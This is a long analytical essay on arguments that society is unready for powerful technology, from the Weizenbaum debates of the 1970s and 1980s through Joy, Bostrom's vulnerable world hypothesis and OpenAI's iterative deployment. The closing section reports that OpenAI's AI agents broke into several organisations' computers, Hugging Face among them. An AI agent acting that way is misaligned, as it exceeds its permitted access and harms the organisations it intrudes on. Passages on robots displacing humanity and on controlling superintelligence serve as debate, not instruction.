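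Buchanan's definition of readiness is one of the few in the early debate that somebody could check. A hospital could slip some wrong diagnoses into a program's output and see whether its doctors caught them. If they did not, the hospital would have a reason to withhold the program and a clear idea of what had to improve. However, the definition covers only the people who operate a system, so a secret police force that could catch its program's errors would count as ready.

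Buchanan thought Weizenbaum's guidelines for research were far too broad, because almost any work on energy, transport or communication that is interesting enough to be used in the next century will have unforeseeable side effects. The appeal to conscience did not reassure him either, because nobody knows what another person's "inner voice" will tell him. He preferred Wiener's policy of dividing tasks between people and machines, which left researchers with useful questions, such as how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output.

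Buchanan's most serious complaint was that Weizenbaum saw no need to explain his reason for stopping recombinant DNA research. Weizenbaum had said that the duty to exempt life from being treated as an object was reason enough, and had asked, "Why does it have to be explained?" Buchanan replied that the research promised great benefits to health as well as dangers. He said the public and its legislators could never make an informed decision about it if scientists would not explain why they halted or continued their work.

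Buchanan's point is especially damaging to anyone who believes society is unready, because a scientist who stops a project without explanation leaves the public as ignorant as before. Explaining the refusal teaches people about the technology and lets them correct the scientist if he is wrong. Wiener had published his own refusal for much the same purpose.

### Kuipers's calmer version

Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory attended a short seminar with Weizenbaum and then tried to state the book's good points without what he called its shrill accusations. Kuipers (1976) made seven points in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*. Several are cautions that few scientists would reject, such as that a scientific description captures only one aspect of a thing, and that facts alone cannot determine what anyone should do.

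In his fourth point, Kuipers recast Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges and psychiatrists. He expected an enormous cultural gulf between human beings and even an intelligent computer. Social scientists know a good deal about how much culture a professional and a client need to share. Calling a computer inappropriate as a judge would then be a *technical* judgement, like deciding not to send a doctor who speaks no French to a village where people speak only French.

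The change makes the objection easier to examine, because researchers could measure how well judges do with defendants from unfamiliar backgrounds and whether a computer does worse. It also makes the objection easier to defeat, since a computer that did better would be acceptable, whereas Weizenbaum wanted a prohibition that would apply even to such a computer.

Kuipers's version still involves value judgments. A study can show that defendants understand their sentences better when the judge shares their culture, but somebody has to decide whether that matters more than consistent sentencing. By his own second point, that decision does not follow from the data.

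Kuipers also addressed Weizenbaum's fear of programs that nobody understands. He thought it extremely unlikely that programmers could solve the problems of intelligence without a deep theory. The large language models of the 2020s are evidence against this, because their makers trained them on huge amounts of text and still understand only part of how they work. Weizenbaum predicted this more accurately, although he expected such programs to come from years of patching rather than from training.

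Weizenbaum and Kuipers differed less on responsibility than it might seem, because Weizenbaum was describing what happened in practice while Kuipers was saying what ought to happen. Weizenbaum had observed in 1972 that nobody was responsible any longer for what large systems produced. Kuipers granted that computers act in unanticipated ways much more than other machines do. But he wrote that until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, it must be "emphatically clear" that a human being is responsible for whatever the computer does.

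Kuipers ended by asking AI researchers not to encourage the belief that a human being is only a machine, because this might weaken people's sense of what they owe each other. He did not ask them to give up any research.

### The quarrel over *The Fifth Generation*

In the early 1980s, Japan's government and its large electronics companies began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and understand speech. Edward Feigenbaum, another of Dendral's creators, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck urged the United States to respond with a programme on the scale of the Moon landing. Weizenbaum reviewed their book, *The Fifth Generation*, in The New York Review of Books on 27 October 1983.

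The book told intellectuals that they would soon be stranded in a "quaint museum" unless they learned to depend on the computer. Weizenbaum replaced the word "computer" with a blank and invited readers to imagine Goebbels filling it with "national socialism". He also attacked the book's picture of the future, in which robots would listen to lonely old people, patients would confide in mechanical doctors, and a newspaper would learn its reader's tastes by watching him read. Weizenbaum said such a newspaper could also tell the police which groups interested the reader.

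Weizenbaum's strongest argument was about why people might welcome these uses of computers. Feigenbaum and McCorduck cited studies from England in which many patients were more candid with a computer terminal than with a doctor who seemed to disapprove of them. Weizenbaum asked why nobody wanted to know what was wrong with the doctors. He made the same point about schools, which were putting computers into classrooms before anyone had identified why pupils could not read. He called the computer "a solution looking for problems" and said it lets people avoid looking at the problems themselves.

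This warning develops Weizenbaum's earlier claim that computers had saved American institutions from having to reform. It is sound, but it does not show that hospitals should delay using computers. A man who hides his drinking from his doctor may tell a terminal about it this week, whereas changing doctors' manners could take a generation. A hospital might reasonably use the terminal while it works on that change.

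The head of the Japanese project had promised that computers would eliminate "distortions in values". In his review, Weizenbaum wrote that the real question was whether people would surrender the right to determine their own values in exchange for convenience and entertainment, though he thought readers would wonder whether computers had the technical power to eliminate such distortions. His evidence that people might surrender this right, which is suggestive at most, was that so many parents left their children in front of a television set without worrying about what they learned from it.

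Feigenbaum and McCorduck exchanged letters with Weizenbaum in the magazine that December. They called him "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor, and said he had failed to recognise the robot companion as a joke. They also proposed their own substitution, saying that if he replaced the computer with reading and writing, he would find that much of the world's wickedness depended on the written word.

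Their substitution exposes the weakness of his. A teacher who correctly told adults that they would be left behind unless they learned to read would sound rather like the passage he had compared to Nazi propaganda. The substitution also repeats Lederberg's point about Gutenberg, that the power to do harm is not enough to condemn an invention. But it doesn't show that computers will turn out as well as writing did. In the letter, they also ignored most of the review, including his charge that they had cited a nonexistent argument by the mathematician John von Neumann.

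Weizenbaum replied that the joke made him more pessimistic. He thought people could and would build the robot companion, and that it fitted naturally into the world the rest of the book described in earnest.

Weizenbaum turned to weapons near the end of his review. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had promised "other compelling reasons" besides defence for an American programme, but he found none in the next forty pages. He told students at MIT and Stanford that most of the companies that would recruit them were looking for faster and more reliable ways to kill people. He wrote that the students should know the end use of their work and decide what they wanted to do with their talents.

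### McCarthy on overconfidence, 1986

McCarthy and Weizenbaum argued again in 1986. Weizenbaum still held that computers would never understand human affairs. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) thought they eventually might, and that a program could even come to know more about people than people know about themselves, as people know more about dogs than dogs do. He called this only an opinion, and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity would ever travel to other galaxies.

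He conceded that some people thought AI was more advanced than it was, and that somebody might trust a program too much. But he had not heard of this happening with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice. If it did happen, he expected the error to be "rudely corrected", like all errors of overconfidence. He added that overconfidence in programs had so far done less harm than overconfidence in the seals of solid rocket boosters.

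He was referring to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had broken up in January and killed its crew of seven. It is a poor example for his purpose. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, and on the night before the accident some of them argued against launching. Managers had enough experience to correct the problem in time, but they went ahead and accepted the need for correction only after the disaster.

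A radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 was a similar case. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Its makers had relied on software for protection that separate hardware had provided in earlier models. McCarthy could hardly have known this in May 1986, and the Therac-25 was not an expert system. Still, the makers stayed confident after the first accidents, so overconfidence may be "rudely corrected" only after several patients have been injured. This matters most for machines whose first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

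McCarthy also defended work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. He did not know how useful AI would be to it and, given the state of the field, hoped it was not vital. He believed the work made nuclear war less likely and would leave more survivors if war came, so he thought each scientist whom Weizenbaum persuaded to stay away made things worse. McCarthy thought most Americans probably shared his opinion of the work, and that Weizenbaum's moral criticism of the people doing it was unwarranted until he addressed that opinion.

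This is a strong argument against judging a scientist's refusal by his good intentions. If he refuses because weapons kill people, he has to consider whether more people will die if his country lacks the weapon. But McCarthy gave no evidence that missile defence would prevent war, and critics feared it would push the Soviet Union into building more missiles. The dispute was about nuclear strategy, on which neither man was an expert.

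### "Not Without Us"

By the mid-1980s Weizenbaum was campaigning openly. Science for the People, the organisation McCarthy had complained about nine years before, published his article "Computers in Uniform" in its magazine as part of *Computing the Future* (1985). In a talk known as "Not Without Us", he went beyond personal refusal and asked his whole profession to withhold its labour. *Computers and People* printed the talk in 1987 as "Nuclear Weapons – And the Simplest Truths".

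Weizenbaum argued that nobody could develop the weapons that threatened mass murder without the earnest and even enthusiastic help of computer professionals, so the arms race "cannot go on without us". He concluded that those who gave this help had little right to curse politicians for failing to bring peace.

He then explained how decent people come to give it. He described a doctoral student who wanted a child to be able to tell a computer aloud to make a cartoon kitten throw its ball to a bear. The computer would have to understand the instruction and turn it into a program. Weizenbaum compared this project with the "pilot's associate", one of three weapons systems in the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American military planned to spend more than $600 million in four or five years. He imagined a pilot telling the system to destroy any tanks it saw without bothering him, and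 the system obeying.

A student who describes his project as a children's game honestly believes the description. Weizenbaum thought such descriptions keep researchers from asking what their work will do, and that their free use of words like "understand" and "decide" for computers makes this worse. He wanted researchers to ask repeatedly what the final use of their work would be, and whether they would be willing to carry out that use with their own hands.

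Many scientists replied that a computer is only a tool, and that they could not know whether others would use it well or badly. Weizenbaum answered that they knew with virtual certainty, because the military would adopt every result it could. If he was right, scientists could not plead ignorance, but they also could not use his question to choose between projects. The children's game, a hospital's records system and a better compiler would all have a military use, and a programmer who refused all such work would have to give up programming.

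Weizenbaum did not want to abolish armies. He wrote that in the present world each state needs a military as a city needs a fire department, though no city needs a fire station on every corner. Some programmers therefore ought to do some military work, so his call for the whole profession to refuse it needs a limit, which he only hints at with this comparison.

Opponents of missile defence chose a narrower target, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Science for the People (1986) reported on scientists in universities and industry who were boycotting it. Thousands of academic researchers pledged to take no money from it. The computer scientist David Parnas, who did not object to military work in general, had resigned from one of the programme's advisory panels in 1985 because he believed that nobody could write software for it that the country could trust, as the whole system could not be tested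 before a real attack. He gave a technical reason that the programme's supporters could check, which is what Buchanan had asked for.

Weizenbaum expected people to say that a boycott could not work because someone else would always do the job. He called the belief that individuals are powerless a self-fulfilling delusion, and perhaps the most widespread mental illness of the time. The belief is partly self-fulfilling, since a boycott fails if everyone keeps working because they expect others to. But he assumed that the arms race needed computer professionals as a group, and it may have needed only a fraction of them. If nine programmers in ten refused, the Pentagon could pay the rest more and give them the most urgent work.

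The missile defence programme kept its funding through the boycott. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but technical obstacles and the end of the Cold War explain that at least as well as researchers' refusal to apply for grants. The pledges bound only the people who signed them, so they did not slow Soviet military programmers.

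## Later arguments that human morality lags behind technology, 2000 to 2019

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that private individuals would soon have the power to kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. The scientists who boycotted missile defence in the 1980s could assume that only governments built such weapons. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that people give up some research altogether.

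### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds machines molecule by molecule. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge. He feared them most because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a germ or tiny machine that reproduces can spread from a single release until nobody can stop it.

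His argument about AI concerned robots. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and that such robots could then make improved copies of themselves and displace humanity. His claim about individuals fits an engineered plague better than it fits robots, since one vengeful biologist might release a plague, whereas he expected competing companies to build the robots. He also found some merit in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who predicted that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. Weizenbaum had warned of a similar dependence in 1972.

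Joy was worried about human immaturity as well as the technology itself. If people had gained more "collective wisdom" over the past few thousand years, he wrote, they could more easily discuss what direction technology should take, and its power would trouble him less. But companies were doing most of the research under competitive pressure, and nobody could profit from publicising the dangers.

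Joy considered building defences instead. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that it might attack living things, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. The remaining option was *relinquishment*, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

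Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave up its own without waiting for other countries, and a 1972 treaty banned them. The American reasoning, which suits Joy's argument well, was that such weapons take enormous effort to develop but terrorists could easily copy them afterwards, so a country that develops them makes itself less safe. The treaty is a poorer example because it provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

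Joy wanted much stricter verification, in laboratories and online. He also wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and whistle-blowers to report cheating. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. Relinquishment is also hardest to enforce where he thought it most necessary. Inspectors can find a uranium plant, but if one person can make a plague with ordinary equipment, inspectors have to watch everybody who owns it. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercion would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

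### Kurzweil on how much to give up

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had first alarmed Joy in 1998 by telling him that people would become robots or merge with them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to abandoning whole fields. He argued that cancer patients would lose future treatments and that a country that gave up research would ruin its economy. A ban would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise".

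The argument that a ban would drive work underground is convincing for a plague that a student could make in a college laboratory. It is much weaker for research that takes billions of dollars and a large, visible facility, since few terrorist groups have either. Companies need enormous data centres to train the most capable AI systems, so a government could enforce a ban on that training more easily than a ban on making germs, though anyone who stole a finished system could copy it.

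Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would continue with nanotechnology but would not build anything that could reproduce in a natural environment. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed a similar guideline. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had also designed a safeguard called the "Broadcast Architecture", in which machines do not carry the instructions for copying themselves and must get them from a secure central computer. If the machines began to multiply dangerously, the operators could stop sending the instructions.

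Fine-grained relinquishment works when people can have the benefit without the dangerous feature. A tiny machine could clear a blocked artery without being able to reproduce in the wild. But Kurzweil conceded that Merkle's safeguard is impossible in ordinary biology, because living cells carry their own instructions. It is also hard to say what AI researchers should leave out, because the same knowledge of chemistry can make a system useful to both drug companies and poisoners.

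Kurzweil took some comfort from how people had responded to computer viruses. He estimated that their defences had kept the damage well below a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks, and he expected a far more intense response to replicators that could kill. He may be right, but people learned to defend against computer viruses through repeated attacks, and they might not survive enough plagues to learn the same way.

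Kurzweil also wanted the police to use computers for surveillance. He said, without giving a source, that intelligence agencies already used automated word spotting to monitor a substantial number of telephone conversations, and that many people did not know it. If he was right, governments were already eavesdropping with speech recognition, as Weizenbaum had predicted in 1976.

### Whether society can slow a technology down

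Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) gave the example of nuclear power. Enthusiasts in the 1950s predicted a reactor in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties sharply slowed the industry. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) added that experts in 1974 had forecast some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100.

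Brown and Duguid rejected the claim that society is falling behind technology, because it depends on the assumption that technology develops by its own logic. In their view, laws, markets and social movements shape inventions as much as inventions shape society. This is a fair objection to Joy, who described technology as almost unstoppable. But it does not refute William Ogburn's idea of cultural lag, because laws can lag behind technology even when society has helped to shape it. American factory workers, for example, waited decades for compensation laws.

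Nuclear power shows that society can slow a technology, but not that it chooses the right ones to slow. A power station is so large that its neighbours can object before construction starts, but nobody can protest against a secret experiment. Slowing nuclear power may also have done harm, because coal-fired stations supplied much of the electricity that reactors might have supplied, and coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have.

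Brown and Duguid also used the example of genetically modified crops. They described boycotts and lawsuits, and quoted a supporter who had declared food biotechnology dead. But American farmers kept planting the crops, and by the late 2010s more than 90% of the country's soybeans were genetically modified.

Brown and Duguid also compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, who calculated that in two centuries population would grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold. By 2000 the population had grown about sixfold and food had kept pace. Brown and Duguid first credited Malthus with helping to prevent the disaster by warning of it. In their longer reply, they instead credited better farming and smaller urban families, and said that Malthus's exaggeration had helped to justify repressive laws against the poor. The second account is more plausible, and it weakens their hope that Joy's warning would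 lead society to prevent what he feared.

They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. But the language models of the 2020s converse fluently, so society had much less time to prepare than their reply suggested.

But they wanted people to put as much energy into inventing institutions as into inventing technology, rather than simply wait. They pointed to the United States in the early twentieth century, when people responded to industrial growth and crowded cities with new laws and many new associations. Their proposal was meant to make society readier, and it could go along with a slower pace of research or replace it.

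### What the biologists paused

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy and cited the history of genetic engineering to argue against him. According to *Weapons and Hope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), Dyson said biologists had assessed the dangers and avoided some applications without holding back scientific progress. He concluded that people should go ahead with research and deal with dangers when they emerge. The best-known episode in that history is the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which some of Joy's readers took as a precedent for restraint. Brown and Duguid noted that the Foresight Institute had modeled its own guidelines on the American rules on recombinant DNA.

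In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that those bacteria did not naturally have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully about a third kind, which used ordinary animal DNA.

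The pause lasted about seven months, slightly longer than the six-month pause that an open letter requested from AI laboratories in 2023. At Asilomar, about 140 people, most of them biologists, replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. Riskier work required special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. Scientists continued to put off only the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in June 1976.

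This history does not fit Dyson's conclusion very well, because the biologists stopped experiments as well as applications, before anyone had fallen ill. But it does not fit Joy's proposal either. The biologists paused a few procedures while they worked out how to do them safely, and did not intend to give up the knowledge.

The biologists also had an easier task than Joy. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and governments funded most of these laboratories and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke the rules. Hardly any companies were involved. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the biologists had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, but that so many scientists now worked for companies that this was no longer true.

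The biologists were mainly trying to prevent accidents, and the conference organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Joy feared people who want to cause harm, and they would not follow a safety rule. The Soviet weapons programme used the new genetic techniques while biologists elsewhere were debating how to contain them.

### Improving people instead

In *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for improving people's motives rather than restricting their knowledge. They write mainly about weapons of mass destruction and climate change, not AI. They describe several moral weaknesses that did less harm in the small groups for which human morals evolved. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and hardly responsible for harm they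 cause together with millions of others, as drivers do when they warm the climate. Their sympathy also does not grow with the number of victims.

Persson and Savulescu add that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Almost any driver could kill several pedestrians in a minute, but few people ever have the chance to save as many lives. In a 2008 article they applied this to drugs that might make people more intelligent. Such drugs would speed up science and put dangerous knowledge within reach of more people, so Persson and Savulescu thought research on moral improvement should accompany research on intelligence. One could make the same argument about an AI system that gives anybody expert advice.

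Persson and Savulescu use *moral enhancement* to mean strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice through education and, if scientists can find safe ways, through drugs or genetic treatment. The evidence that such drugs would work is weak. Early experiments suggested that the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but later reviewers doubted this. Other experiments suggested that it made people favour their own group, a tendency that Persson and Savulescu want to overcome.

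The bioethicist John Harris objected in 2011 that moral enhancement threatens freedom. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man strong enough to stand but "free to fall". Harris argued that there is no virtue in doing what one must, so someone made incapable of evil by a drug gets no credit for being good. He also thought that acting well requires judgement. Someone may have to use violence to stop a murderer, and a drug that dulled aggression would make that harder too. He preferred to improve moral behaviour through education and better reasoning.

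Persson and Savulescu answered that a kind person who would never consider torturing a child is no less free than a cruel one, so a treatment that gave other people a kind person's motives need not make them less free. They also imagined a "God Machine" that would change people's intentions only when they were about to do something gravely immoral. The machine would remove the freedom to commit such acts, but they thought saving lives could justify that loss.

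Their first answer defends mild enhancement well, but mild enhancement would do little to stop the lone attacker Joy feared. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might lower the risk from a weapon anyone could use by only 5 or 10%.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a million people would use the weapon, and that destroying civilisation might take anything from one attacker to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the number of attackers to 500,000 prevents destruction only if it would take more than 500,000. The span from 500,000 to a million is about 0.3 of one tenfold range, because log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3, and there are six such ranges, so the risk falls by 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5%.

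To stop every attacker, a government would have to give everyone, including people who refused it, a treatment that never failed, and Harris's objection would then be very strong. Milder enhancement could achieve more where a few leaders make the decision. Bostrom notes that war becomes less likely if even a few powerful states become more peaceful.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom had written about AI in particular in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" because its power so far exceeded its maturity. A sensible child would put the bomb down and find an adult, but Bostrom thought that with many children, each holding a separate trigger, one was bound to press it just to see what would happen. He therefore doubted that anyone could stop the research. He conjectured that if science continues at all, people will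 eventually acquire every important capability that technology can give them.

He proposed instead to change the order in which technologies arrive. He called this principle differential technological development and had first stated it in 2002. For example, a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the engineered disease than a year after it. For AI, he wanted researchers to learn how to control a superintelligence before anyone could build one.

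The order in which two dangerous technologies arrive may also matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30% chance, but that a superintelligence under human control could protect people from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 70%. But if rushing to build superintelligence left researchers too little time to learn how to control it, and its risk rose to 50%, it would be better for nanotechnology to come first.

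The proposal does not require every country to stop, since even a small change in timing may help. Bostrom adds in 2019 that if civilisation is getting better at handling dangerous inventions, people may have reason to delay the riskiest ones. This is a conditional form of the readiness argument, and he does not claim that civilisation is in fact getting better at handling them.

The proposal requires people to recognise which technologies are dangerous, which Joshua Lederberg had doubted anyone could do. Sometimes people can. For example, Bostrom advises against work on separating uranium with lasers, because it might make bombs much easier to build and would make nuclear energy only slightly cheaper. AI research is harder to classify. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably is a safety measure, but it also makes the system more useful, and the profits may pay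 for a more powerful one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck, and people cannot un-invent a technology.

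Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

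In his main thought experiment, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, few would listen, but telling them would spread the secret. Bruce Buchanan had asked scientists to explain why they halt their research, but in this case the explanation would be dangerous. Even if physics were banned, students would wonder why, and some would work out the reason.

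Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home | Policing in every country that stops almost every attempt |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | Weapons that favour whoever strikes first | A global authority that can bind states |
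| Many people each do slight damage that adds up | Much worse global warming | Global rules that every state enforces |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

The first kind of vulnerability changes the argument about human morality. Even if most people are decent, a civilisation could perish because it cannot stop the few who are not. The last kind could destroy even a wise and well-governed society, so it would be misleading to blame that destruction on a lack of readiness.

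To show what reliable policing might take, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI software analyses what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the recording and can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. Because the system would take years to build and a new danger might give only days of warning, a government might need to build it beforehand and keep it on standby.

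Bostrom writes that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he does not recommend the system or judge whether this reason outweighs those against it. He grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. He also grants that political progress might end permanently if a pernicious ideology captured a world government.

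These dangers are especially serious if society is unready for powerful technology, because the officials running the system would be no wiser than the people they watched. The system would also make many mistakes. Suppose one person in a million is plotting an attack, and the software detects every plotter but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 100 innocent people for each plotter, or about 800,000 in a world of eight billion. Bostrom thinks that if attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Hardly anyone would accept this before an attack, and harsh treatment might turn some innocent people into plotters.

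In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that he had seen no data on whether small groups were becoming able to do more damage with weapons such as bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also warned that, just as lawyers say "bad cases make bad law", very unlikely but extreme scenarios may be a bad guide to policy.

The missing trend is weak evidence against Bostrom, since a single discovery could make mass destruction easy without any trend before it. But this also makes his hypothesis very hard to refute, because however long civilisation survives, the next discovery might destroy it. That possibility alone does not seem enough to justify watching everybody all the time. There is a better case for the limited measures Bostrom suggests against engineered germs, such as background checks on workers in certain laboratories and restricting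 DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

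## The reply that society learns by using AI, 2019 to 2026

Joy and Bostrom asked how to keep a dangerous technology from people who are not ready for it. Many AI developers answer that people become ready for a technology by using it, so withholding AI keeps them unready. If they are right, a long pause would not help people prepare. OpenAI has based a policy on this argument. It releases successive AI systems so that people and institutions can adjust to each one, and it calls this *iterative deployment*.

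### GPT-2

The policy grew out of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The program could continue almost any opening in fluent paragraphs, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published a model about 8% of the size of the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).

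OpenAI also said it was controlling the release of GPT-2 and not the research because the techniques behind the model were so basic that nobody could control research on them without slowing AI as a whole. It knew that other laboratories could copy the model, so it hoped only to gain some time for discussion.

In May, OpenAI replaced its refusal with a plan to publish larger and larger versions, checking for misuse after each one before releasing the next. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts four sizes released over nine months, ending with the full model in November. Meanwhile, selected universities and security researchers studied the larger versions privately.

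OpenAI's report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), found little evidence of misuse. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had asked readers how credible they found the program's articles. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so publishing the full model seemed to add little danger. People are supposed to learn this kind of lesson from gradual release, because nobody could have known the difference without testing both models.

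The experiment provides less evidence about society as a whole. Nine months without much visible misuse is weak evidence, since successful forgeries go unnoticed. OpenAI also had little control over the timing. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August, and by November other groups had released larger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the company finished its schedule anyway, to give other developers a complete example to learn from. The people who adjusted were mostly researchers. Most of the public first used a language model three years later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

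OpenAI later judged its caution over GPT-2 excessive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, who had led the company's policy research, disputed this account, arguing that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already iterative deployment. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but credited it with leading the company to its strategy (Altman 2026, *Our principles*).

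Brundage has the stronger argument in this dispute. A company that releases a system in steps withholds the later steps for a while, so gradual release is a mild form of restraint. Supporters of gradual release and people who want a pause disagree mainly about how long to wait and what should end the wait.

### Why release in steps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI distrusted planning without such experience because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It wanted above all to avoid situations where society had only "one shot to get it right".

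A later version of the argument, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, assumes that AI improves gradually. If dangerous AI arrived in a single leap, people would learn little about it from their experience with weaker systems. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. The argument therefore fails to the extent that a new system can do kinds of harm that its predecessor could not.

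Suppose AI gains 2 units of capability a year, and society can absorb 2 units a year, but only from systems that people can use. If companies release their systems every year, society is never more than 2 units behind. If they keep everything in their laboratories for five years and then release it, society faces 10 units at once.

The reply that society learns by using AI is a good argument against secrecy but a weaker one against a pause on building. If companies stop building more capable systems, they will have no hidden stock to release when the pause ends. Capabilities could still jump then, because chips and algorithms may improve during the pause, as Bostrom pointed out.

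Publishing in steps also does not help enough if AI improves faster than society can adapt, so the policy needs some limit on pace. OpenAI accepted this in 2023, writing that developers might have to slow down at critical moments to give society time to adapt, even if they had solved the technical problems of safety. It added that it would change its plans significantly if the dangers of releasing systems outweighed the benefits.

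### OpenAI's position in late 2026

In April 2026, Altman described a broader policy of resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment. Under this policy, OpenAI would help society prepare defences, such as countermeasures that work against any new germ, and society would deal with each level of AI capability before the next. In October, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, he told Politico more bluntly that "some bad things are going to happen as society figures out the resilience", though he would not accept a risk of catastrophe.

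He defended the policy again on 18 November, at a conference in New York. By then, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the computers of several organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* that Altman called these incidents lessons and said the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe was to confront it with reality. But in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, he says it would be "very bad" if the world and the companies treated the next four years like the last four. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

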